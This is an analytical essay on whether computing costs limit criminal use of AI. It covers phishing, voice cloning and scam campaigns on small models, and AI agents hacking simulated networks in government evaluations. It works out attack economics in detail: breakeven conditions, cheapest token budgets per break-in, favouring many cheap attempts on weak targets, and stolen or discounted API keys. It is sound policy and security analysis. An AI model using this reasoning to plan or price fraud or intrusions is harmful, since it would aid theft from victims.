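# Does the cost of computing power limit criminal use of AI?

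## The claim that cost limits criminal use of AI, and how to test it

Computing power is one of the main expenses of artificial intelligence (AI). Companies that build the strongest AI models spend billions of dollars a year on it, and each use of a finished model requires more computing power that someone has to pay for. Criminals also use these models to write fraudulent messages, clone voices and break into computer networks. If computing power is expensive enough, criminals should be unable to afford some of these uses.

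Some AI policy assumes that dangerous AI needs expensive hardware. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on the makers of models that took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, although *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes the operations count as a very imperfect proxy for risk whose merit is that it is easy to measure. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, in part to keep critical technology from "malicious state and non-state actors", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Neither measure is aimed mainly at crime for profit, and the chip rules are chiefly about China, but criminals are a good case on which to test the assumption.

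### What the money buys

In AI, "compute" means the processing power used to train or run a model. People measure it in operations, processor-hours or money. Most of it comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips originally developed for computer graphics that also suit AI.

Training is the expensive, one-off process that produces a model. Computers feed large amounts of data through the model and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, until its output improves. A model often has billions of weights, and anyone who has the file containing them can run the model without its maker. Some makers publish this file for download, and their models are called open-weight. Others keep the file on their own machines and sell access to the model. Many frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time, are available to the public only through this kind of access.

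Running a trained model to produce output is called inference, and each run costs money. Providers usually bill by the token, a chunk of text about three quarters of an English word long, so a 300-word letter comes to about 400 tokens. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, gives a price of $120 per million output tokens for OpenAI's GPT-4 in early 2023, and roughly a fifteenth of that for the later GPT-4.1, which performs about as well on many tests. At those prices, the letter would have cost about five cents with GPT-4 and a third of a cent with GPT-4.1. Long tasks cost more than these figures suggest, because a model that works step by step may write many pages of reasoning and failed attempts before it delivers a result, and the user pays for those too.

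Besides cost, guardrails hinder criminals. These are the training and monitoring that make a model refuse harmful requests or lead its provider to ban the user. A criminal can escape the provider's monitoring by running an open-weight model privately, but then has to find processors to run it on.

### Three different claims

People who say that cost limits criminal use of AI may mean that criminals cannot afford to train strong models, to run them at all, or to run them at scale. The evidence differs for each of these claims.

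The claim about training is the most solid. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went into the final training runs of models it released. Ransomware victims worldwide paid $813 million that year, according to a figure from the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis cited in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). All those payments together would have covered only about a sixth of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute.

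That barrier applies only to the most advanced capabilities at any given time, though. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) describe how the largest spenders reach new capabilities first, and how cheaper chips and better algorithms then lower the cost of reproducing those capabilities until many others can afford it. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A criminal may not have to wait for training to get cheaper. Pilz and colleagues point out that once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can use the model without paying to train it.

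Running a strong model costs much less than training one. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue for governing AI by controlling chips, which are physical, countable and made by very few companies. Yet they concede that a single copy of a model can run on relatively little compute, and that controlling chips works less well against small deployments, especially when the model's weights are easy to get.

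The best argument on the other side is in Ord (2025), where *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* considers a future in which models gain ability mainly by using more compute on each task. Using a rough conversion between training and inference compute, Ord suggests that a model trained with 10²⁴ operations might, with ten thousand times the usual inference, perform like one trained with 10²⁷. That would undermine the legal thresholds, since a model well below the line could perform like one well above it. But relying on inference would also shift costs from the model's maker to its user. Someone who stole the weights would still have to pay for the inference, and open-weight models would become less dangerous for the same reason. On Ord's account, extra inference helps most with long problems whose solutions are easy to verify, so the argument may well apply to finding a flaw in software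 but hardly applies to writing a scam message.

In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) write that attackers have long had to choose between one crude attack on everybody and long work on a single rich target, because tailoring an attack to each of a million victims took too much human labour. Language models could do the tailoring. The researchers built several prototypes and judged some still too expensive to use widely in 2025, though they expected falling prices to change that. Puri accepts that limits on compute can restrict campaigns whose damage grows with their size, but adds that small campaigns can also do serious harm.

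Practitioners disagree about how much cost matters. In July 2026, researchers told the news site Axios, for *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier*, that high costs were among the barriers that had kept cybercriminals from adopting AI, but that those barriers were starting to fall. One of them, Aaron Walton of the security company Expel, said hackers still preferred Claude and ChatGPT because open models require considerable expertise and computing resources. *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums*, a review of criminal forums by the security company ReliaQuest, found that offenders face the same token costs as everyone else. One forum discussion included the argument that a model able to hack on its own would cost more than most criminals can afford. Puri holds that cost is no real obstacle to many harms, based on simulated disinformation, fraud and deepfake campaigns,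 nearly all of which consumer-grade hardware could handle.

These people don't quite contradict one another, because they are describing different uses of AI. Walton discussed running open models, the forum discussion was about an autonomous hacking system, and Puri's simulations mostly involve generating text, pictures and sound with small models. Each could be right about their own case. Going further requires comparing the computing cost of a particular attack with what it earns.

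### When compute cost stops an attack

Let *p* be the chance that an attempt succeeds and *V* the takings if it does. Let *c* be the compute bill the offender actually pays, and *k* all the other costs of the attempt: labour, infrastructure, laundering the money, and expected punishment, which is the chance of getting caught times how bad that would be. On average, the attempt pays if

*pV* > *k* + *c*

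The cost of compute stops an attack that would otherwise be worth making only if *pV* is greater than *k* but not greater than *k* + *c*. If *pV* is below *k*, the attack would lose money even if compute were free.

Security researchers already use conditions much like this one. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) models an attack as worthwhile only if the benefit, multiplied by the chance of getting past the defender, exceeds the cost of launching it. Carlini and colleagues multiply the profit from each victim by the number of victims and subtract the cost of developing the attack. Because neither model has a separate term for compute, neither can show whether compute or something else determines if an attack is worthwhile. The condition here therefore gives compute its own term, *c*.

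Suppose an attempt has a 5 percent chance of bringing in $20,000, so the expected takings are $1,000. If the other costs come to $700, the offender can spend up to $300 on compute before the attempt loses money on average. Spending $100 on compute leaves an average profit of $200, while spending $500 leads to an average loss of $200. In the second case, the cost of compute makes the attack unprofitable. If better defences then halve the chance of success, expected takings fall to $500, which is less than the $700 in other costs, so the attack would lose money on average even if compute were free.

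The same calculation can start from cost per success, which is the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of success. If an attempt costs $800 ($100 for compute and $700 for everything else) and has a 5% chance of success, each success costs $16,000 on average and brings in $20,000. This version is useful because experiments often report a model's cost per attempt, which can be low even when the cost per success is high.

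*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* describes a hypothetical ransomware gang of ten people who make 200 attacks a year, succeed in 6.4 percent of them and collect $165,000 from each success. That is an average of about $10,600 per attack. After the ransomware supplier's cut and other expenses, the paper estimates that each member makes perhaps $150,000 a year, or about $7,500 per attack for the whole gang. The members' time is worth $1,500 per attack if valued at $30,000 a year each, the paper's figure for a Russian cyber professional's salary. Compute would therefore have to cost roughly $6,000 per attempt, successful or not, before this gang gave up. That figure is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the inputs are modelling assumptions that were checked for plausibility.

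Guardrails can add to an offender's labour (*k*), because getting round a refusal takes time. They can also reduce the chance of success (*p*), because an offender who gives up and moves to a weaker model may succeed less often. ReliaQuest makes the second point in defence of imperfect guardrails. Neither effect should be attributed to the price of compute.

The test assumes an offender who wants money and can tolerate average results. It fits fraud and extortion better than harassment or sabotage, which it fits badly because *V* is then whatever the act is worth to the person who commits it.

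### List price, price paid and the victim's cost

The letter *c* stands for what the offender actually pays, which can differ greatly from the list price, the provider's advertised rate for ordinary customers. ReliaQuest found a forum seller offering official API keys at 80 percent off, though it could not fully verify the seller's claims. An API key is a secret string that lets software use a paid AI service, which bills the key's owner. In the example above, a compute bill of $500 at list price stops the attack, but with 80 percent off, the offender pays $100 and goes ahead.

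If the seller stole the key, its owner is billed $500 for use that cost the offender $100. An offender who steals the key directly pays nothing for compute, although the work of stealing it counts toward *k*. The $500 measures the harm to the victim. A large bill on a hijacked account does not show that the thief could have afforded that much compute, or would have bought any of it at the list price.

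### The older method, and money needed up front

An offender may not use AI even if the attack passes the test, because most offenders already have a method and AI has to improve on it. In the example, the AI attack with a $100 compute bill earns $200 on average. If the offender's usual method earns $250 for the same effort, they will earn more by keeping it, even though the AI attack would be profitable. This may be part of what the researchers in Axios meant when they listed "little incentive to change tactics" alongside cost.

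Carlini and colleagues searched half a million emails from the collapsed energy company Enron for passwords and other secrets, once with a conventional scanning tool and once with language models. The conventional tool cost $1.50, and the cheapest language models cost roughly $60 to $100. For the extra money, a language model found over 600 passwords, compared with slightly more than 300 for the conventional tool, and fewer of its hits were false. The researchers calculated that the model was worth its price if a password was worth more than 40 cents, assuming a human could weed out false hits for free. Below that value, a thief would do better to steal passwords with the conventional tool, so a compute price that keeps criminals from using AI may not reduce the crime itself.

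An up-front cost works differently because it can stop someone whose attack would eventually make a profit. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models an attacker who pays a fixed cost to adopt AI, plus a cost that rises with the amount of AI used. Buying GPUs imposes a similar fixed cost before the first attempt, which an attacker can mostly avoid by paying by the token.

An offender who pays by the token can still run out of money before an attempt succeeds. With a 5 percent chance of success, twenty attempts bring one success on average, but the chance that all twenty fail is 36 percent. By then the offender in the example has spent $2,000 on compute, plus any other costs due before money came in. An established gang can absorb that loss and continue. A beginner with $1,000 can make ten attempts at most, and the chance that all ten fail is about 60 percent.

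## Fraud, phishing and voice cloning on ordinary hardware

The cost of compute is less likely to stop fraud than to stop most other crimes. Scam emails, false social media posts and cloned voices are short outputs, and a model small enough for a home computer can produce them. Puri makes the most detailed case for this view, measuring how small capable models have become and estimating how much compute several well-known campaigns would have needed.

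### How small a capable model can be

Puri collected test results for more than 5,000 open-weight models from a leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Each model's score was its average on six tests of skills such as mathematics, reasoning and following instructions. The model size needed to score 35 percent fell about tenfold in a year. That was a middling score; the best model reached 52 percent.

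A model's size matters because producing one token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per weight, and because the weights have to fit in the processor's memory. A model with 30 billion weights takes up about 60 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per weight, which is more than a gaming card usually holds. Storing each weight in half a byte reduces that to 15 gigabytes, but the model loses some accuracy.

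Epoch AI found that one top gaming GPU, costing under $2,500, could run models that matched the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. The comparison relies on benchmarks, and developers may tune small models to do well on particular tests. For example, Phi-4, a Microsoft model with about 15 billion weights, beat the original GPT-4o on a test of difficult science questions, by 57.5 percent to 49. But on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers, it ranked well below GPT-4o and slightly below the GPT-4 of June 2023. The votes are probably a better guide to how well a model writes persuasive messages.

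*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 100 open-weight models on facts of varying obscurity and found no clear sign that newer models knew more than older ones of the same size. Reasoning can be compressed into fewer weights, but each unrelated fact needs additional storage. This is a modest handicap for fraud, because an offender can give a small model the facts it needs about a victim.

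### Four campaigns in simulation

Puri based the simulations on real cases. One is modeled on a 2015 fraud in which people posing as employees of the networking company Ubiquiti persuaded staff to transfer more than $46 million. In the simulation, a model sends about ten emails to each of 1,000 employees over two weeks. Another recreates a network of 13,000 automated accounts that posted about 65,000 tweets about the Brexit referendum. A third produces 100,000 fake nude images, roughly the number of downloads of DeepNude, a 2019 app that made such images from ordinary photographs. In the last, a model carries out a phone scam by holding a live conversation in a cloned voice.

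Each campaign breaks down into steps that generate text, images or sound. Puri ran such steps on a V100, an older data-centre GPU, and recorded how many operations and how much memory traffic they needed. Many details of a campaign are uncertain, including the length of the emails and the size of the model. Puri therefore used Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly drew these details at random from plausible ranges, to estimate a range of likely compute needs. Puri then raised the upper limits tenfold to allow for extra work, such as researching victims, and cut the lower limits tenfold to allow for more efficient software.

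Most of the resulting ranges fell within the capacity of a single V100 or an M2 Ultra, an Apple desktop chip. Ten V100s exceeded the upper limit for every campaign, and Puri put their second-hand price at "mere thousands of dollars". The live phone call uses little compute in total but needs a fast processor, because the system has one or two seconds to transcribe what the victim said, compose a reply and speak it. A network of fake accounts doesn't need that speed, because it can write its posts overnight.

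These estimates cover only compute. The Ubiquiti simulation assumes that the attacker already controls the company email accounts, and the phone simulation leaves out any compute used to fit the voice model to a particular person.

### Why a lower compute threshold would not help

Governments could respond by lowering the compute threshold for their rules. Puri estimated the compute used by several ordinary tasks to see what a lower threshold would catch. The table compares those estimates with the range for the phishing campaign. That range follows from Puri's inputs at two operations per weight per token, before the tenfold widening.

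| Task | Trillions of operations |
|---|---|
| Transcribing a day of calls at a 20-seat call centre | 10–100 |
| Screening a day of email for 1,000 employees | 100–1,000 |
| Phishing campaign against 1,000 employees | 1,000–750,000 |
| Recognising objects during four hours of automated driving | 10,000–100,000 |
| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins | 100,000–1,000,000 |
| Training a recommendation system once | 1,000,000–10,000,000 |

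Puri concludes that every ordinary task needs more compute than any of the harmful campaigns, but the estimates for the call centre and the email screening are not higher than those for all the campaigns. The screening figure also looks too low, because 1,000 employees with 100 emails of 100 tokens each comes to 10 million tokens, not the 800,000 in the paper. Correcting it would raise the estimate to about 10,000 trillion operations, which is still well inside the range for phishing.

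The argument against a lower threshold still holds, because it depends only on harmful and ordinary tasks overlapping in the computing power they use. A limit low enough to stop the phishing campaign would also stop the protein research and the training of the recommendation system. An offender could try to stay under it by splitting the campaign across several machines or spreading it over more weeks. A regulator would need to know what the computation was for in order to tell phishing from protein research.

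The largest phishing campaign in the table uses less than a ten-millionth of the compute specified in the EU's threshold, which in any case counts only compute used for training.

### Whether small models fool people

This assumes that models with fewer than 30 billion weights are good enough for these crimes, which Puri admits nobody has fully proved. The assumption looks safest for pictures and sound. Puri cites one experiment in which people recognised fake faces from a small image model about 60 percent of the time, slightly better than guessing, and another with a similar result for speech from very small audio models. Commercial voice cloning may not be much harder to detect. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) describes a study in which listeners identified AI voices about 60 percent of the time and mistook a clone for the real person about 80 percent of the time. The studies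 used different recordings, so the similar percentages don't prove that small and commercial systems are equally good.

*SENTRY* (2026), a paper on detecting fake voices during calls, cites a large study in which AI voices got more than 36 percent of people to comply in emotionally charged scenarios. The study's researchers also judged several commercial voice systems cheap enough for automated phone fraud to make economic sense.

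The largest experiments on persuasive text concern politics. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, tested messages from 24 models on 25,982 people. The frontier models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller, and their small advantage seemed to come from staying coherent and on topic. If so, a small model that can write a coherent, relevant message would be nearly as persuasive as a large one.

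Conversation gives a model more chances to persuade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people discuss political issues with various models. A model with 8 billion weights shifted opinions by about 6 percentage points. It shifted them by about 9 points, matching a 2024 version of GPT-4o, when a specially trained version of GPT-4o picked the most promising of at least a dozen possible replies at each turn. The small model therefore had help from a much larger one. Across all the models, ten times as much training compute added about 1.6 points, less than the 3.5-point difference between two versions of GPT-4o. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared newer frontier models and found Claude models generally the most persuasive and Grok consistently the least.

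Giving up money or access, as fraud victims do, is a bigger step than changing a stated opinion, though. The closest test of small models in actual phishing comes from Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*. They sent phishing emails to staff at a German university as part of its security training, using open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion weights to tailor messages from public information. About 10 percent of the people who received a tailored email clicked the link (330 of 3,177), compared with 3.9 percent for generic emails. When a security researcher spent seven minutes on each message, the rate was about 24 percent (24 of 99).

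The headline comparison between tailored and generic emails is somewhat too favourable to AI, because everyone who received a tailored email had some public information online, while most of those who received a generic one had none. Among staff with public information online, 32 of the 547 who received a generic email clicked, or about 6 percent. Tailoring didn't quite double that rate.

The university set its spam filter to let the emails through, and the researchers gave their email-writing model extra training on examples from GPT-4o. Both would tend to raise the experiment's click rate. But the university had also warned staff that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably lowered it. The click rate also measures only the first step towards a theft.

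A larger model might close the gap with the human expert. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* that 54 percent of recipients clicked in fully automated emails, the same share as in emails by human experts, compared with 12 percent in a control group. Their 101 participants were split among four groups, so the percentages are rough, and they can't be compared directly with those from the university experiment. Puri cites an earlier version of this work as a test of Claude 3.5 and points out that several open models with fewer than 32 billion weights have since overtaken Claude 3.5 in LMArena's rankings. A home computer could therefore plausibly match the result now, but the university experiment is a reason to wait for a direct test before concluding that it can.

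More information about the victim doesn't reliably make phishing more effective, whatever the size of the model. At the university, the people with the most public information clicked least, at 6.3 percent, compared with more than 12 percent for the others who received tailored emails. In *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), 180 American workers judged phishing emails written by GPT-4o with four levels of personal detail. The odds that people would say they'd open the link rose by 28 percent with each extra level, but wrong or vague details made them suspicious. The participants knew the emails were fake, so their answers show what they found convincing rather than what they would do at work.

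### The bill for 10,000 tailored messages

Writing 10,000 tailored emails of 300 words each takes about 4 million tokens, which would cost $32 at the price of GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, so $32 is best treated as a ceiling. Reading about the recipients takes more compute than writing the emails. Czybik and colleagues found that the two steps together took about 45 seconds of GPU time per email. That puts the cost of 4,010 emails at about $120, or 3 cents each, assuming a GPU rents for $2 an hour and including $20 for web searches.

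At that rate, 10,000 emails would cost about $300 and take one GPU just over five days. A person spending seven minutes on each would need nearly 1,200 hours.

If the click rates from the university carried over, tailored emails would bring the fraudster about 1,000 clicks and a generic email about 600. The $300 spent on compute would therefore buy about 400 extra clicks, at 75 cents each. If one click in a hundred led to a theft of $1,000, each click would be worth $10 on average, and the extra clicks would bring in $4,000. Tailoring the emails would be profitable unless compute cost more than that, which is over thirteen times the estimate.

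The other costs of a fraud can easily exceed the $300 compute bill. Some contact details are free because employers publish them, but the fraudster also needs accounts to send from, a convincing website and a way to collect the money. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from operations in Southeast Asia that build false romantic relationships with victims and then push them into fake investments. Identities for social media profiles cost $70 to $100 each, and one worker described copies of an investment website selling for a little over $200. Ten identities and a website would therefore cost $900 to $1,200, three or four times the compute bill for the emails. If we assume a launderer kept a fifth of the $10,000 takings, that would add another $2,000. Unlike the compute bill, the launderer's cut grows with the takings.

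Labour is the larger expense that AI might replace. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, Gressel and colleagues found that 87 percent of the staff, many of them victims of trafficking, contacted targets and won their trust. The remaining 13 percent included those who extracted the money, laundered it and ran the technical systems, and cheaper text generation would do little to replace them. The researchers also had 22 volunteers chat for a week with a human and with an AI agent that posed as one. The agent got 46 percent of the volunteers to follow a request, compared with 18 percent for the human operators. The trial was small and did not test models that run on a home computer.

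## Network intrusion, where more spending buys more success

Breaking into a company's network can take a skilled person days, and each step depends on the results of the last. AI does this work as an agent, meaning a model that runs commands and uses the results to select the next step until it succeeds or its budget runs out. One attempt can use tens of millions of tokens, compared with a few hundred for writing a scam email.

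### What a larger budget buys

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, worked with the security company Irregular to measure how much a larger token budget helps AI agents hack. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, agents attempted hacking exercises with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Their success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Going from 25 million to 50 million tokens helped about as much as going from 1 million to 2 million, but took 25 times as many extra tokens.

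The attempts were still cheap. At the 50-million limit, AISI paid about $10 for an average run and less than $60 for the most expensive one. Irregular limited the number of turns instead, and its average costs ranged from under $1 for easy exercises to nearly $100 for a few hard ones.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* gives a likely reason for the steady rise. For each of 78 hacking exercises and 211 software tasks, researchers took the successful run that used the fewest tokens and compared its token use with the time a skilled person would need. Token use grew as human time raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1, so a task that takes a person twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. Each increase in the token budget therefore allows models to complete some longer tasks.

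AISI's rough examples are thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These are only a loose guide because they rise faster than the fitted relationship, under which a 40-hour week at a few million tokens an hour would use a few hundred million. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of task that the best models could finish 80 percent of the time rose from about 2 hours of human work to about 14.

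### A simulated attack on a company network

Most of these exercises test one skill at a time. AISI also built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines where an agent must complete 32 steps to take full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours in its blog but 14 in its technical paper, a discrepancy that Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* points out.

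In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability, became the first model to finish. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that it finished in 3 of 10 attempts, with up to 100 million tokens for each, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

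By July, four publicly released closed models had completed the attack, according to a joint assessment by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI (2026). The best two succeeded in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, succeeded in 1 of 10.

No model AISI tested could finish with a budget below 30 million tokens. It is less clear whether even larger budgets would help. AISI found in April that Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens. But McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) found in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that the newer checkpoint levelled off before that point, while still completing fewer than all the steps on average. On the narrower exercises, all ten models they studied were still improving at 50 million tokens.

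The Last Ones is easier than a real attack on a well-run network. The agent starts with access to the network, so it doesn't have to break in. Nobody is watching for intruders, no security software blocks the agent, and it isn't penalized for setting off alarms. The designers also made sure that a route to the goal existed. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it access, but draws no conclusion about whether it could attack well-defended ones.

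Irregular has since tested a later model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on real, current software and hardware with no planted flaws. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's successful runs would also have cost substantially less at the same price per token. But neither model solved any challenge in the hardest category, and Astra did not succeed against targets with the strongest protection.

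### The price of an attempt

The best-known estimate of the cost of an attempt at The Last Ones is far too high. Breunig (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, put the cost at $12,500, based on 100 million tokens at $125 per million. Crosley (2026), in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*, points out that this was Mythos Preview's price for output. Input cost $25 per million, and most of an agent's tokens are input because the model rereads the record of its work each time it acts.

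In July, AISI reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Bowley, in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, had already found a figure of about $80 in AISI's technical paper. Both are well below list price. Even at Opus's input rate of $5 per million tokens, 100 million tokens would cost $500. Caching probably explains the difference, because providers steeply discount text the model has recently processed.

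Mythos Preview's token prices were five times those of Opus, so with a similar mix of tokens an attempt would have cost about $425. Bowley estimated $880, assuming that the harder final steps would also take more tokens. That estimate looks too high, because both models had the same limit of 100 million tokens and the $80 Opus run had already reached it.

| Basis of the estimate | Cost per attempt | Successes | Cost per success |
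|---|---|---|---|
| Breunig: every token at the output price | $12,500 | 3 of 10 | $41,700 |
| Bowley: five times Opus, plus extra tokens | $880 | 3 of 10 | $2,900 |
| Five times AISI's price for Opus | $425 | 3 of 10 | $1,400 |
| The same, with the newer checkpoint | $425 | 6 of 10 | $700 |

The lower figures are still estimates, since AISI has not published the price of any run that finished. Ten attempts is also a small sample, so a model that succeeds in 3 of 10 could plausibly have a true success rate from 7 to 65 percent. At $425 an attempt, that means about $650 to $6,000 per success.

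The hypothetical ransomware gang described earlier could spend roughly $6,000 on compute per attempt before giving up. The cost of compute would therefore stop it at $12,500 but not at $425, although The Last Ones covers only part of what such a gang has to do.

Bowley argued that a human expert would still be cheaper, at $1,750 to $2,625 for 14 hours at British rates. At the corrected price, the model is cheaper than the expert. But a criminal gang may pay much less for labour. At the salary of $30,000 a year assumed for the hypothetical gang, 20 hours of work cost about $300, less than a success with either version of Mythos Preview. A gang that already employed someone able to do the job would have had little reason to switch to the model, but a gang without such an employee could have bought a skill it lacked.

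Cheaper models don't necessarily make a successful attack cheaper. AISI estimated that a run cost $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, but neither model finished the attack.

### Many short attempts or a few long ones

An attacker can also save money by choosing how long to let each attempt run. Irregular proposed using cost per success to judge whether an attack makes economic sense. On hard exercises, AISI and Irregular found that cost per success first fell as the budget for each attempt grew, because very short attempts almost never succeeded. It then rose, because longer attempts used more and more tokens on runs that had already gone wrong.

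The logarithmic rule shows where the lowest point should fall. The derivation is the author's own illustration, not a result from AISI. Let *T* be the number of tokens per attempt, in millions, and *q* the price per million. If the chance of success is

*p* = *a* + *b* ln *T*

then the compute cost per success is

*qT* / (*a* + *b* ln *T*)

Adding 1 percent to the budget adds 1 percent to the cost of an attempt and 0.01*b* to *p*, the chance of success. While *p* is smaller than *b*, this raises *p* by more than 1 percent of its current value, so the extra tokens reduce the cost per success. Once *p* is larger than *b*, extra tokens increase the cost per success, which is therefore lowest where *p* = *b*.

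AISI describes a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 percent with 50 million. Fitting the rule to those two points gives *b* = 0.078, so each doubling of tokens adds about 5 percentage points. The cost per success is lowest at about 2.9 million tokens per attempt, where just under 8 percent of attempts succeed. At AISI's average price of 20 cents per million tokens, such an attempt costs 57 cents and a success costs about $7. With 50 million tokens, an attempt costs $10 and a success $33.

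On these numbers, many cheap attempts beat a few expensive ones. An attacker with a long list of possible victims would try each one briefly, break into the poorly protected ones and abandon the rest.

Even small costs besides compute favor longer attempts. If each attempt also costs $5 for preparation and checking the results, a success with the short attempts costs $72, because the attacker pays the $5 about thirteen times. The best budget rises to about 15 million tokens, which brings the cost of a success down to $39. When initial access to a victim costs hundreds of dollars, it is more economical to let the model run for much longer.

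The rule also describes an average over many exercises. A single target may need a minimum amount of work, as The Last Ones does. If that minimum is more than 3 million tokens, a thousand attempts of 3 million tokens each will all fail. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs a tenth as long. On software and mathematics tasks in which the agent works in a lasting environment, as an intruder does, the ten short runs raised the share of tasks solved by only 3 to 6 percentage points. Even that gain appeared only near the largest budgets, and some of the newest models did worse with short runs. The researchers did not make this comparison for hacking tasks.

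Repeated attempts on one target help only if they can fail for different reasons. Crosley calculates that a model with a 3 in 10 chance of success on each try would succeed at least once in ten tries 97 percent of the time, if the tries were independent and the target did not change. But if the model fails because it can't correctly analyze some part of the network, it will probably fail there again.

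Failed attempts can also alert the victim. Suppose each failure has a 10 percent chance of shutting the attacker out permanently. An attacker making the short attempts above, which succeed 8 percent of the time, would eventually get in 46 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for the long attempts. The cheaper short attempts are the better choice when there are thousands of poorly defended targets and losing one hardly matters, but paying for the long attempt is better against a single well-guarded target.

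### What it costs to find a flaw

Attackers often start by looking for a vulnerability, a flaw that lets them use software in ways its makers did not intend. They then need an exploit, code that takes advantage of the flaw. Several tests from 2026 measured the cost of parts of this work and found it to be low.

*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues at RAND, 2026) tested Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on a set of hacking exercises, including some that people with 2025 chatbots had almost never solved. Claude Code solved them all for less than $20 in total, with prompts that required no real knowledge of hacking. Crosley collects other examples. GPT-5.5 spent $1.73 on an exercise that had taken an expert about 12 hours. The open-weight GLM-5.3-Flash turned public details of a fix to the Chrome browser into a working exploit for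 $20.40, with eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of human attention.

These prices are for successful attempts, and in each case someone already knew there was a flaw to find. AISI did not know whether there was one when it spent two weeks searching a test copy of its own research platform for weaknesses. According to Crosley, one model found a five-step route into the system using under £150 worth of tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000 worth. AISI's most experienced engineers had to separate serious reports from noise, and their time probably cost far more than the tokens. A basic commercial alert system missed the agents' activity, while a more advanced one flagged some of it.

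The most complete accounting comes from October 2025, when Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project with Anthropic, tested many cheap attempts on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. They ran GPT-5 once on each of 2,849 contracts with no known flaws, using a simulator so that nobody lost money. Each run cost $1.22 on average. The model found two contracts it could steal from, so the cost per success was $1,738, more than a thousand times the cost of an attempt.

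Simulated takings averaged $1,847, and compute used up 94 percent of that, leaving a profit of $109. A compute bill 7 percent higher would have caused a loss. Xiao and colleagues consider their cost figure a rough upper bound, because a thief could rule out many unpromising contracts before running the model.

### Whether defenders have to outspend attackers

Breunig took AISI's results to mean that security had become a spending race. If a model keeps finding ways in for as long as someone pays, defenders have to spend more tokens finding flaws than attackers will spend exploiting them. Breunig compared this to proof of work, the system in which computers compete to add entries to a cryptocurrency's ledger and those that do the most computation usually win. The mistaken price of $12,500 doesn't affect this argument. Crosley notes that cheaper tokens lower costs for both sides but change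 who can afford to attack.

The programmer who writes as antirez thinks the comparison with proof of work is wrong. Enough computation will eventually produce an answer in proof of work, but a program has a limited number of flaws, and repeated runs of one model eventually repeat earlier searches. After that, only a more capable model will find anything new. antirez cites a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that arises from several faults combined. In antirez's tests, weaker models pointed to some of the faults but did not work out why they were dangerous together. On this view, the side with better models and earlier access to them has the advantage.

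Evidence from defenders partly supports each of them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that the number of serious vulnerabilities found at 21 organisations rose sharply after Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview. In May the number was 262 percent above its 2025 baseline. Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in usage credits, so Epoch AI could not tell how much of the rise came from a better model and how much from more spending. But in curl, a heavily checked data-transfer tool, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Spending seems to matter most for code that few people have examined, and much less once other tools have found the easier flaws.

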